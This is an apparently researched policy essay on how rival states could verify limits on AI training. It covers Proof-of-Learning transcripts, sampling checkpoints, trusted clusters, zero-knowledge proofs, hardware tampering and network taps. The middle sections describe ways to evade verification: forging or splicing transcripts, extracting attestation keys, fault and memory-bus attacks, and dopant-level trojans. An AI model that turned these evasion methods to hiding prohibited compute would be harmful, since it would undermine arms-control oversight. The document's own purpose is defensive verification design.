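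A protocol of this kind sets rules for how the owner trains and reports, and a procedure the verifier uses to accept or reject a transcript. The verifier must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, for some small δ₁. A forgery is a transcript that differs from the true one by more than a set amount, measured by the number of data points added or removed or by how far the settings have changed. The protocol is "J-efficient" if the verifier's check takes at most J computing time. It is "F-hard" if no method that takes less than F computing time can produce forgeries that pass with probability above 1 − δ₂. The aim is to make J small and F so large that forgery is impractical.

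The definition leaves two gaps. A state could omit a little data from its transcript without the transcript counting as a forgery, which matters if a small amount of banned data is enough to teach the model something dangerous. Also, if δ₂ is small, the definition only excludes forgeries that pass nearly every time. That may be good enough against a covert adversary, who would be unlikely to rely on a forgery that fails half the time.

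No known protocol meets the standard. Baker and colleagues are slightly more hopeful, because a verifier who could account for all of a state's large-scale computing would also limit how much computing the state could use for forgery. This would bring the problem closer to ordinary Proof-of-Learning, but only if the verifier had already found all the chips.

The verifier also sees only one shard of the real model, so the state could try to invent the rest. Shavit suspects this is about as hard as forging a whole transcript. The invented layers would have to give the real ones the right inputs throughout training and have a believable training history of their own.

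He suggests three ways to make forgery harder.

- **Seeded starting weights.** The owner must generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so the verifier can regenerate them. Otherwise a state could report one long run as several short ones, each "starting" where the last one ended. Jia and colleagues also allow a run to start from an existing model if that model has a valid proof, which would cover the further training of older models.
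- **Commitment in advance.** Before training starts, the chip's firmware logs a hash of the settings and the data. The owner doesn't yet know which weights a snapshot will catch, so it can't commit to a false transcript designed to end at them.
- **Secret tests.** The owner has to hand in its transcript without knowing how the verifier will examine it. The IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret for the same reason. A forger could get past every published test and still fail one that nobody had mentioned.

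Reinforcement learning makes a declared run much harder to check. The model produces its own training data by attempting tasks, so the owner can't commit to the data or put it in a random order before the run begins. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) suggests committing to the random seeds behind the attempts, so that a verifier with the right checkpoint could regenerate them. This works best when a fixed rule scores the attempts, as when a program checks the answer to a maths problem. If another trained model does the scoring, that model needs its own proof. Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of training to check, and verifiers have a growing need to check it because, according to the paper, it is increasingly important to the abilities of leading models.

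### How many segments to re-run

The amount of computation needed to check a run depends on how much of it the state has forged. Suppose the owner of the same 10²⁶ FLOP run on 38,600 H100s saves 10,000 evenly spaced checkpoints after the start, so each of the 10,000 segments covers about four minutes of training. Suppose also that in some segments the state trained the model on prohibited data and listed harmless data in its place. If the verifier re-runs one of those segments with the listed data, the resulting weights won't match the saved checkpoint.

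Let f be the share of segments that are false and r the number that the verifier picks at random. As with sampled chips, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)^r

The verifier has to re-run 230 segments to have a 90% chance of catching a state that forged 1% of the run. The table gives the chance of detection in other cases, with a small correction because the verifier never picks the same segment twice.

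| False portion of the run | 30 segments re-run | 230 segments re-run | 1,000 segments re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 segments (3 days) | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 segments (7 hours) | 26% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10 segments (43 minutes) | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| 1 segment (4 minutes) | 0.3% | 2.3% | 10% |
| **H100s needed to finish the check in a month** | **116** | **888** | **3,860** |

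The bottom row of cases is more dangerous than it looks because a state could join the records of two real training runs and present them as one. Every segment would be genuine except the one at the join, and 230 re-runs would find it only 2.3% of the time. To catch this, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as checking for a jump in the weights.

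Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computing needed to re-run each segment. With 100,000 segments, the same 230 checks would use 0.23% of the run's computing instead of 2.3%, and about 89 H100s could do them in a month. But the owner has to store all the checkpoints until the verifier has finished. A model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At that size, 10,000 checkpoints would need about 8 petabytes and 100,000 would need about 81. They would need more if the training method keeps running totals that also have to be saved.

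These percentages assume that re-running a false segment always exposes it. The attacks on Proof-of-Learning show that this may be wrong. As with tampered chips, checking more segments doesn't help against a trick that works every time.

Eliminating the rounding noise would leave forgers less room. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forced the chips to add numbers in a fixed order while training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The results were then identical down to the last bit. Training slowed by between 1.6% and 8.2%, and the slowdown was greater for longer inputs. In principle, the verifier could then set ε to zero.

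Chips also make mistakes. The paper cites a rate of about one silent error for every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of chip time, so the example run, which takes about 28 million chip-hours, would contain between 280 and 2,800 errors. If each one changed the weights, a verifier who re-ran 230 segments would find between 6 and 56 mismatches caused by chip errors, compared with about two caused by forgery if a state had forged 1% of the run. The verifier would need some way to tell a faulty chip from a false record, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem.

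### The trusted cluster

Re-running even one segment requires the real data and weights. Shavit proposes doing this on a trusted cluster, a separate set of chips that both sides accept. The owner needs to know that nothing it loads there can leak, so the cluster has no outside connection and no storage that outlasts the check. The verifier needs to know that the cluster runs the check correctly and that the owner hasn't rigged the cluster. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together if there is nobody they both trust.

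The owner first reports only hashes of the transcript, one for each checkpoint, one for each piece of data and one for the settings. This fixes the transcript before the verifier chooses which segments to re-run. The owner then loads the real files into the cluster, which hashes them to confirm that they match the reported hashes. The cluster re-runs the chosen segments, compares the results with the checkpoints and the logged shard, and outputs "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.

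If the transcript passes, the cluster can check it against the treaty. It might search a random sample of the data for code that exploits software flaws, or run agreed tests on the finished model. The verifier learns the outcome without seeing the data or the model.

The owner will be nervous about running a rival's secret tests on its most valuable files, but the verifier loses its advantage if the owner can read the test program first. Limiting the program's output to one word makes the tests easier for the owner to accept, provided that the cluster has no other way to send information out.

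Checking is also difficult because different types of AI chips round numbers differently, so Shavit suggests a separate checking cluster for each type. To check a run on Chinese chips, the United States would then have to trust a cluster of Chinese chips, and China would face the same problem with American ones. But the two sides could concentrate their scrutiny on hundreds of chips instead of millions.

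Trusted clusters would have to grow along with the computing they check. As a cheaper alternative, Shavit suggests asking the owner for extra checkpoints within a segment, which the owner could recompute in its own data centre. The trusted cluster would then have less to re-run, and a forger might be unable to produce convincing checkpoints. Baker and colleagues still list trusted clusters among the things that need to be built.

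### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might make the trusted cluster unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can convince the verifier that a calculation on secret inputs gave a certain result, without revealing the inputs. The verifier can check the proof in seconds, and the guarantee is mathematical, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Producing the proof, however, takes far more computation than checking it. Shavit concluded in 2023 that the technique was too slow for long training runs on large models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that training is much harder to prove than a model's answer to a question, because training takes so long, involves randomness, and consists of steps that each depend on the one before.

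The largest demonstrations so far cover a small part of the problem. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review VeriLoRA, a system that proves single steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the existing model unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each proof took 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for full training, proving every step of a month-long run would take the original chips more than 80 years.

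*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving the finished model's test score instead. The trainer commits to a set of weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then proves what score those weights achieve. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, however long the training had lasted. This method would suit a rule that requires certain tests or caps a model's score. It can't enforce a limit on training compute or a ban on certain data, because the proof doesn't cover how the trainer arrived at the weights.

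Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the training itself, but only at steps that an auditor picks. Before the run, the owner commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the model. During training, the chips publish hashes of selected intermediate results, and network taps independently record hashes of the traffic between servers. When the auditor picks a step, the owner re-runs it on its own chips and produces a zero-knowledge proof that a random sample of the numbers agrees with the published hashes. The sampling works like the choice of segments above. If 1% of the entries in a table of results were changed, checking 4,605 entries at random would miss the change with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

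| Work | What the proof covers | Model size | Cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA, in Xia and colleagues' review | One step of training a small add-on | 3–13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the step | Demonstrated |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on the auditor's questions | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds for the main operations | Prototype |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled steps of a full training run | 405 billion | 2–10% of the cost of training | Proposal |

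The last row is an estimate. On a $100 million run, most of the $2–10 million would come from the slowdown caused by keeping the arithmetic exactly repeatable. That slowdown has been measured only on the much smaller 7-billion-parameter model. The proofs would add about $326,000, because the auditor would ask for many small proofs and only ten that cover a whole training step. Each of those ten would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips.

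Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would check the chips' actual arithmetic, including the rounding. This is an important advantage over earlier systems, which first convert a model's calculations into a simpler kind of arithmetic. Those systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, so the result may not match a logged snapshot.

For now, the proposal covers only the first and longest phase of training, and only for "dense" models, which use all their weights on every input. It leaves out reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through a few specialised parts of a larger network. It can't yet handle DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, both Chinese mixture-of-experts models, so a treaty between the US and China would need the proposal to be extended to such models from the start. The network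 taps also can't capture data moving between chips inside the same server.

The June 2026 paper rates a different problem as the riskiest. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to change each weight, for a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. The paper's first target is a model with only one million parameters, and if that is impossible, the protocol would have to be redesigned. If it works and the other open problems are solved, the paper expects a deployable proof of concept about 36 months after publication, around the middle of 2029.

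## How a state could tamper with monitored chips

Every check on a training transcript compares it with fingerprints that the chips logged. A state that can make its chips log false fingerprints, or none, may not need a clever forgery. The chips sit in its own buildings, and since 2025 academic teams with small budgets have repeatedly broken comparable protections on commercial processors. Shavit hopes a physical inspection would expose most tampering. That seems reasonable for attacks that cut into the AI chip itself, but some other attacks leave very little evidence.

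### Why possession helps the owner

Attestation depends on a key that must stay secret inside the chip. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Nvidia burns this key into the fuses of each H100 during manufacture, and only one small security processor on the chip can read it. They had to reconstruct much of the design from patents and intercepted messages, because Nvidia publishes few specifications and keeps most of the firmware closed. A state can assign more people to the same work, and it can recruit or bribe someone who already knows the design.

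The owner also has time to practice. It can buy more chips of the same model, ruin hundreds of them while learning to open one cleanly, and leave the monitored chips alone until the method works, so inspectors never see the failed attempts.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that hardware security usually protects a user's secrets from outsiders, whereas monitored chips must be secured against their own users. They add that the tools for tampering are getting cheaper, including electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits and ion beams that can alter them. Chipmakers need the same equipment to find out why chips fail. Newer chips are harder to attack because their parts are smaller and lie under more layers of wiring, but this also makes it harder for inspectors to find anything hidden in them.

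The record of such protections is mixed at best. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security hardware. They also cite the iPhone as a more encouraging example. Breaking into iPhones was routine in the early 2010s, but no publicly known method now works on one with up-to-date software. Apple achieved this over many years, with full control of the design and a strong commercial incentive.

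### Six kinds of tampering

The costs below are rough, and several rest on a single published attack.

| Kind of tampering | Access needed | Rough cost | Trace left | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key extraction | The chip, or the memory beside it | Under $1,000 for the cheapest attack on a server; a well-equipped laboratory for a key inside an AI chip | A damaged package, or nothing obvious if the attacker only watched the memory | A separate key for each chip, cancellation of stolen keys, a search for one identity in two places |
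| Induced faults | The chip, and months of practice | Cheap equipment, expensive labour | Crashes and restarts, sometimes marks on the circuit board | Sensors for abnormal voltage, repeated checks |
| Interference with memory or connections | The server | $50 to $1,000 per device | The added part, until somebody removes it | Better memory encryption, unannounced inspections |
| Old or altered firmware | Control of the server's software, or the chipmaker's help | Almost nothing per chip once somebody knows of a flaw | A wrong version number, unless the report is also false | Blocked downgrades, prompt updates, randomly timed queries |
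| Counterfeit or swapped chips | Spare chips and a workshop | Mainly the price of the chips | Mismatched parts or behaviour | Parts that refuse to work with strangers, measurements taken at the factory |
| Changes in design or manufacture | The designer or the factory | High once, then almost nothing per chip | Possibly only a change inside the silicon | Comparison with the design, destructive teardown |

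A state that copies a chip's key can produce that chip's signatures on any other computer. If every chip has its own key, the state has to steal a key from each chip it wants to impersonate, and a verifier who notices one identity in two places has good evidence of cheating.

In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip at a chosen moment, for instance by briefly lowering its supply voltage, so that it mistakenly skips a security check. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues did this to the security processor in AMD's server chips in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), and could then forge attestation reports. The chip works normally afterwards. Failed attempts tend to crash it, so repeated unexplained restarts would be a useful warning if someone other than the chip's owner recorded them.

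Swapping requires less skill. The state could show inspectors a chip that has followed the rules but carries the serial number of one used to break them. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres, so workshops for this kind of work exist. They suggest pairing components, so that each part checks the identity of its neighbours and won't run in a new combination. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explores identifying an individual graphics chip by small differences in the timing of its memory, without relying on a key from the manufacturer. A verifier could in principle record these timings at the factory and compare them during an inspection, though an owner who controls the surrounding software might try to imitate them.

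Baker and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which the state puts a few non-compliant chips into a cluster of compliant ones. The non-compliant chips could exchange data without logging it, or an unmonitored processor could send instructions to a monitored AI chip. To prevent this, each compliant chip could require a certificate from every other chip in the cluster before working with it.

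### The breaks of 2025 and 2026

Cloud companies already sell a product, called confidential computing, that resembles what a verifier needs. It sets up a protected area inside a processor that even the machine's owner supposedly can't read or alter. The processor encrypts the area's memory and attests to the software running there. Intel's main version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

Nvidia's AI chips also offer confidential computing, but they rely on a protected area on the ordinary processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks two documents, one signed by the Intel processor and one by the Nvidia chip. Gu and colleagues warn that if an attacker takes over the processor's protected area, the AI chip's protection effectively fails too.

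Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, exploited this dependence. They put a small device between a server's memory and its processor to observe the encrypted data passing between them. Because the encryption turns identical data into identical ciphertext, they could recognise patterns and work out a secret signing key. The key came from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trustworthy, and with it they could sign a statement that any software they chose was running under protection. They also passed off a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own while running their AI work without protection.

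Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts it at about 15 minutes. The attacker must also control the operating system, which a chip's owner can do.

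A second device, Battering RAM, cost about $50. It behaves normally while the server starts up and passes the checks made then, but flipping a switch later makes it redirect protected data, its inventors told The Hacker News (2025). *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a third hardware attack, which researchers disclosed in September 2026. It silently discards some of the data a processor sends to memory and breaks both Intel's and AMD's protection.

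Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning it never promised to stop them, and AMD took the same view. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. SecurityWeek reports that Intel has also urged customers to protect their machines physically. Researchers often exclude physical attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models using Intel and Nvidia hardware, doesn't cover devices attached to the memory connection or AI chips that have been physically swapped.

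This is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from Microsoft, since Microsoft guards its buildings against outsiders, but under a treaty the guards work for the prover. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from machines in places known to be secure. A verifier has no such place on the prover's territory unless inspectors or their equipment stay there.

Other attacks don't require opening the hardware. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misdirected traffic between the parts of an AMD processor during startup, which let an attacker read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The method worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware, and AMD issued patches. The same laboratory at ETH Zurich found two more attacks. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) tricked AMD's security processor into writing values chosen by the attacker,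 and *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) could read and alter memory inside a protected area that had passed every attestation check. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) broke the same AMD protection through a feature that lets one processor core handle two tasks at once.

Software attacks leave no mark for a physical inspector to find. Vendors can usually fix the flaws, but the fixes take time to arrive. According to The Hacker News, AMD dated its fixes for two further flaws, Mior and Skyfall, 12 August 2026, but planned to send the firmware to server makers only in November and December. For owners who put off updates, Shavit proposes confirming remotely that the new version is installed, which works only if the flaw doesn't also let the owner forge the attestation.

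Flaws in the signature check are worse, because they let an owner load altered firmware that the chip accepts as genuine. Google found one in AMD's processors in February 2025, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Baker and colleagues note that malicious firmware can also hide its own changes, because firmware reports on itself. Some of the first code a chip runs is fixed permanently at the factory, so a flaw in that code can be corrected only by replacing the chip.

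The connections between AI chips are another weak point. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers using Nvidia's B300 systems can confirm that the chips are in protected mode, but can't yet verify the software that manages the switches between them or the routes it has set. Shavit's idea of exempting teaching and research chips whose connections are too limited for a large training run depends on knowing how the chips are connected.

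None of these attacks extracted the key burned into an Nvidia chip, and none falsified a weight snapshot, since no snapshot system exists yet. An AI chip's main memory is also inside its package, so an attacker would have to cut the package open to observe it, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. Shavit's hope is therefore more plausible for the AI chip than for the processor next to it. But any scheme that also relies on the processor, for example to describe which program was running, is limited by the processor's weaker protection.

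Using many machines wouldn't protect such a scheme either. The earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, used 38,600 H100s. If each server holds eight H100s and two processors, like the server Gu and colleagues tested, the run uses about 9,650 processors. Taking every key would require about 2,400 hours at 15 minutes per processor, or a little more than one person's working year.

### Changes made in the factory

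A state that controls the chipmaker can build a weakness into every chip before sale. Baker and colleagues note that the designer could keep copies of the secret keys, sign a firmware update that switches off the logging, or understate the chip's speed so that the owner can do more training than the verifier thinks possible. A verifier can catch false speeds by testing the chip against known chips, and the parties can agree to cancel the designer's signing keys. A hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuit, is much harder to deal with.

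The most worrying type of tampering changes the dopants, the traces of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to make transistors work, and leaves the wiring alone. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that changing the dopants in a few transistors can permanently fix their output while the circuit's layout looks untouched. They used this method to weaken a random-number generator based on Intel's design. Its output should have been as unpredictable as a 128-bit number, but an attacker who knew of the change had to guess only 32 bits, or about four billion possibilities. The weakened generator still passed its built-in test and standard statistical tests. If a chip chose its secret key with such a generator, the chip's maker could work out the key.

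A year after that paper, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues largely refuted the claim that nobody can find such a trojan, although people often cite the earlier paper as proof of it. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, they took a chip that used the same principle, stripped it down to the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, and photographed it with an electron microscope. They could distinguish all four combinations of dopants. The method takes a lot of work, because this layer could require up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring.

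Larger changes are easier to find. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues had one team make 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, so that the files no longer matched the finished silicon. A second team compared the files with microscope images of the chips and found 37 of the changes. This is a good result, but even the chip with the smallest features was made with a 28-nanometre process, several generations older than the H100's. The researchers also assumed that the original design contained nothing malicious, which a treaty verifier can't always do.

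### Making tampering visible

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of protection. A tamper-resistant chip makes an attack too expensive for some attackers. A tamper-evident chip lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened. A tamper-respondent chip reacts to an attack, for instance by erasing its keys. They reserve "tamper-proof" for designs that no relevant attacker could defeat. Shavit's sampling scheme needs only tamper evidence, which is easier to achieve.

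Manufacturers could mount a chip so that nobody can remove and replace it without visible damage, or embed it in a material that is hard to cut cleanly. For stronger protection, they could enclose the electronics in a wrapper that acts as a physically unclonable function, which produces a secret key from tiny, random manufacturing differences. The device measures the wrapper's electrical properties when it starts and computes the key from them. Drilling through the wrapper changes those properties, so the device gets the wrong key and can't decrypt its secrets. The wrapper doesn't need a battery, unlike an alarm that has to keep working while the chip is in transit. A more common type of physically unclonable function, based on a chip's memory cells, identifies the chip but doesn't protect anything around it.

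Much of this technology comes from smart cards and other small devices, but AI chips draw hundreds of watts, and a wrapper that blocks drills also tends to trap heat. False alarms would also be expensive. If each chip wrongly erased its keys once a century on average, a cluster of 38,600 chips would lose about one a day. O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has tested the existing protections extensively on AI chips.

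Open designs would let both sides look for weaknesses before a chip is made. OpenTitan, which Google helped start, and Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed, both publish designs for a root of trust. Caliptra is intended to sit inside large data-centre chips, so it is closer to what a treaty would need. But neither side can tell from a published design what is in a particular chip. Baker and colleagues warn that the open component could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to anything that matters.

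Checking a chip for hardware trojans takes three steps. Examiners have to show that the silicon matches the claimed layout, that the layout matches the claimed circuit, and that the circuit has no back door. Baker and colleagues treat this as an unsolved research problem for AI chips. For the first step, a laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time and scans each with an electron microscope. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so to save time the laboratory could strip different copies of the chip to different depths and scan them all at once, though this would destroy more chips. Examining only the security component would greatly reduce the work, but a trojan might be elsewhere on the chip.

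X-rays can image a chip's interior without stripping its layers. In 2024, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues imaged a piece of a commercial processor at a resolution of about four nanometres, which is fine enough to show the smallest wires. But they needed a particle accelerator, and the piece was only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, while an H100 measures about 800 square millimetres. Such images would also probably not reveal changed dopants. X-rays may help inspectors check a suspicious spot, but for now they can't replace teardown.

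The cost of teardown depends on how many chips the state has altered. If a factory put a trojan into one chip in ten, 22 teardowns would give a 90% chance of including an altered chip. If it put the trojan into every chip, one teardown would be enough. But if the state altered only the 38,600 chips it needs for a prohibited run, catching that run would take the 14,500 examinations a year calculated earlier. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use, destroying that many chips would cost about $435 million, not including microscopes. Inspectors would do better to use cheap, harmless tests on most sampled chips and reserve teardown for a small random share and for chips that look odd.

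### Three decades of trusted electronics for warheads

Nuclear inspectors and the states they inspect have faced a smaller version of the same problem since the 1990s. To verify that a state is dismantling real warheads, an inspector wants to measure the radiation from a sealed container. The measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so researchers proposed an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host fears that the device will leak the data, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. Shavit's trusted cluster, which reports "passed" or "failed", gives both parties the same reasons for distrust.

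The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 but never put them into use. Britain and Norway later designed and built a simple one together. Researchers still have no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden weakness, and they have had little success building jointly trusted processors other than very simple ones.

Some researchers have responded by using older hardware. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around the processor of the Apple II home computer. The chip dates from 1975, when nobody had a reason to rig it for warhead inspections. It has only a few thousand transistors, few enough for people to examine under a microscope, while an H100 has about 80 billion. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston had proposed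 a way to compare warheads that avoids electronic processing of secret measurements altogether.

This record is a good reason to be sceptical of any plan that needs rivals to trust a large processor completely. It is a weaker objection to random inspections, partly because AI chips can be studied more thoroughly than warheads. A warhead inspector has few objects to examine and can't take them apart. AI chips are made by the million, so a verifier can buy identical ones, attack them for years and cut them up. Missing one altered chip also matters less, since a large training run needs thousands.

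### Deterrence without proof

Shavit's claim is compatible with the lesson from warheads because Shavit asks only for deterrence. No inspection can prove that a chip is clean, since inspectors may miss tampering they don't know to look for. Deterrence requires only a believable estimate of how often inspectors would notice tampering (the factor q in the sampling formula), but nobody has one yet.

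Governments could test how well inspectors detect tampering by paying skilled teams to tamper with chips in any way they liked, mixing those chips with untouched ones and counting how many the inspectors find. Baker and colleagues call for adversarial testing of this kind, and say that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to do it. The results would apply only to attacks that the teams thought of, so a state with a better method could still evade detection.

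The verifier can keep sampled chips, or detailed images of them, and examine them again later with better tools. The owner can't test its tampering against those tools in advance. The dopant trojans looked undetectable in 2013 but were visible under a microscope in 2014. A government that tampers with thousands of chips therefore risks detection for as long as anyone keeps the samples.

The reliability of inspections also depends on who made the chips. If American inspectors examine Nvidia chips in China, they can get the design files, the expected firmware and help from Nvidia's engineers. China had no part in making the chips, so it would have to alter them afterwards, and tampering at that stage is the most likely to leave physical traces. Inspections look fairly promising in this case, provided they cover the whole server and the firmware is up to date.

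Chinese inspectors checking Nvidia chips in the United States would be in a much worse position. The US government has legal power over Nvidia and could have demanded a change to the design before the chips were made. The inspectors could ask for the full design and take chips apart, but this would reveal Nvidia's most valuable secrets to a country that is trying to replace its products. Even then, they would have to search 80 billion transistors for a back door that its designers had years to hide. American inspectors would face the same problem with Chinese-made chips.

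Designing better chips would help only slowly, because existing chips are expensive to replace. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, a small part of today's stock, would cost $120 billion. They say the existing security features may be good enough, but think it more likely that the flaws can't be fixed without a major effort. Until chips are more secure, a chip's own log can catch an owner who did not help make the chip, but to check American data centres, Beijing would need evidence from equipment that no American company designed.

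## Monitoring chips that nobody trusts

A state that trains a prohibited model in secret must eventually get something out of the data centre, either the finished weights or the model's answers. A verifier can therefore treat every chip and server as compromised, put its own equipment on the cables, and make the owner account for whatever passes through them. This would suit the Chinese government, because the equipment monitoring American data centres could be Chinese. Most of the parts already exist. The harder problems are work that stays inside the building and data that leaves by another route.

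### One request, from the cable to the verdict

The most detailed design is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. The draft assumes that the prover and the verifier are rival governments, each working with all of its own companies.

Suppose somebody asks an American company's chatbot a question. The question reaches the data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. The cable from the gateway to the AI servers runs through a passive splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that some light crosses from one to the other. The splitter sends one copy of the signal to the servers and the other to the verifier's network tap, which cuts the traffic into chunks and hashes each one. The tap runs no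 software and doesn't interpret the contents, so hackers have very little to attack. The tap also hashes the chatbot's answer, which leaves by the same cable.

The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A second splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends, and the owner compares it with hashes computed from its own record of the traffic to make sure nothing else is leaving. The tap doesn't add timestamps, because their last few digits could hide a message, so each side records when a hash arrives.

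The owner has to keep the original traffic, or be able to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of what each part of it was. Chatbots produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that packaging each token for sending adds about 200 bytes. At that rate, 576 chips producing 1,000 tokens a second each would add roughly 10 terabytes to the record every day.

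Later, perhaps much later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the owner to produce the traffic behind them. The owner loads it into an isolated room on its own site with three small clusters of computers: one the owner trusts, one the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster checks that the traffic matches the hashes, pieces together the question and the answer, and runs the declared model on the question to see if it gives the same answer. It then checks the work against the treaty, for instance by confirming that the model is on an approved list. A short verdict leaves the room only if all three clusters agree.

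The owner fails the check if they can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match its hash. If the model gives a different answer, or if the clusters' results differ, an investigation follows.

The room does the same job as Shavit's trusted cluster, but the two governments no longer have to trust the same computers. Rerunning a large model still takes fast AI chips, which are as hard to trust as the originals. Cankaya would give these chips the question but not the owner's claimed answer. A much simpler computer would hold the claimed answer and compare it with the chips' answer, so a rigged chip couldn't pass the test by copying.

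### What each side has to trust

| Part | Who has to trust it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | Nobody | The verifier hashes their traffic |
| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Both can inspect them, and they contain no processors |
| Network tap | The verifier | The owner recomputes every hash |
| Equipment that forwards the hashes | The owner | The verifier's tap gets a copy of what was forwarded |
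| Computers in the isolated room | Each side trusts its own | No verdict leaves unless they agree |
| Guards, cameras and inspectors | Both | Mixed teams watch one another |

A rigged tap might send a hidden message in the colour or timing of its light. The owner therefore uses forwarding equipment to convert the signal to electricity and back to light, which removes anything hidden this way.

Network packets also contain fields with arbitrary values, such as the number that starts a connection, and the owner could use these to smuggle data past the tap. Cankaya and colleagues propose overwriting them with random numbers. If one side chose the numbers, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans up packets in a similar way, but it runs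 on a programmable switch. A treaty would probably need one with its functions fixed in the circuitry, and Cankaya and colleagues report that nobody has made one. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The owner can still hide instructions or data in incoming requests, because customers can type whatever they like. The design focuses on data leaving the building, which has to match the output of a declared model.

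The isolated room is the part most likely to worry the owner, because it contains a rival's programmable computers working on the owner's weights and customer data. Even a few leaked bits could matter. A machine rigged to give a wrong result could leak one bit by blocking the verdict, so the parties would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. The room might need only three racks, which makes strict guarding affordable.

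### How exact the recomputation must be

If honest reruns often gave slightly different answers, the owner could hide a message in the differences and blame rounding. *Bit-exact* recomputation would remove this excuse. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of language models run on four types of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and H100. The verifier needs to know the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the owner split the model across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and the owner can log it. Bit-exact recomputation also avoids the gradual drift that makes training hard to reproduce. But Cankaya describes the software that imitates the chips' rounding as a proof of concept. He demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion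 weights and didn't optimise it for speed.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a more tolerant test. The verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts each token of the output. Whatever the computation can't predict sets an upper limit on how much hidden information the output could carry. The paper includes a plan for a prototype.

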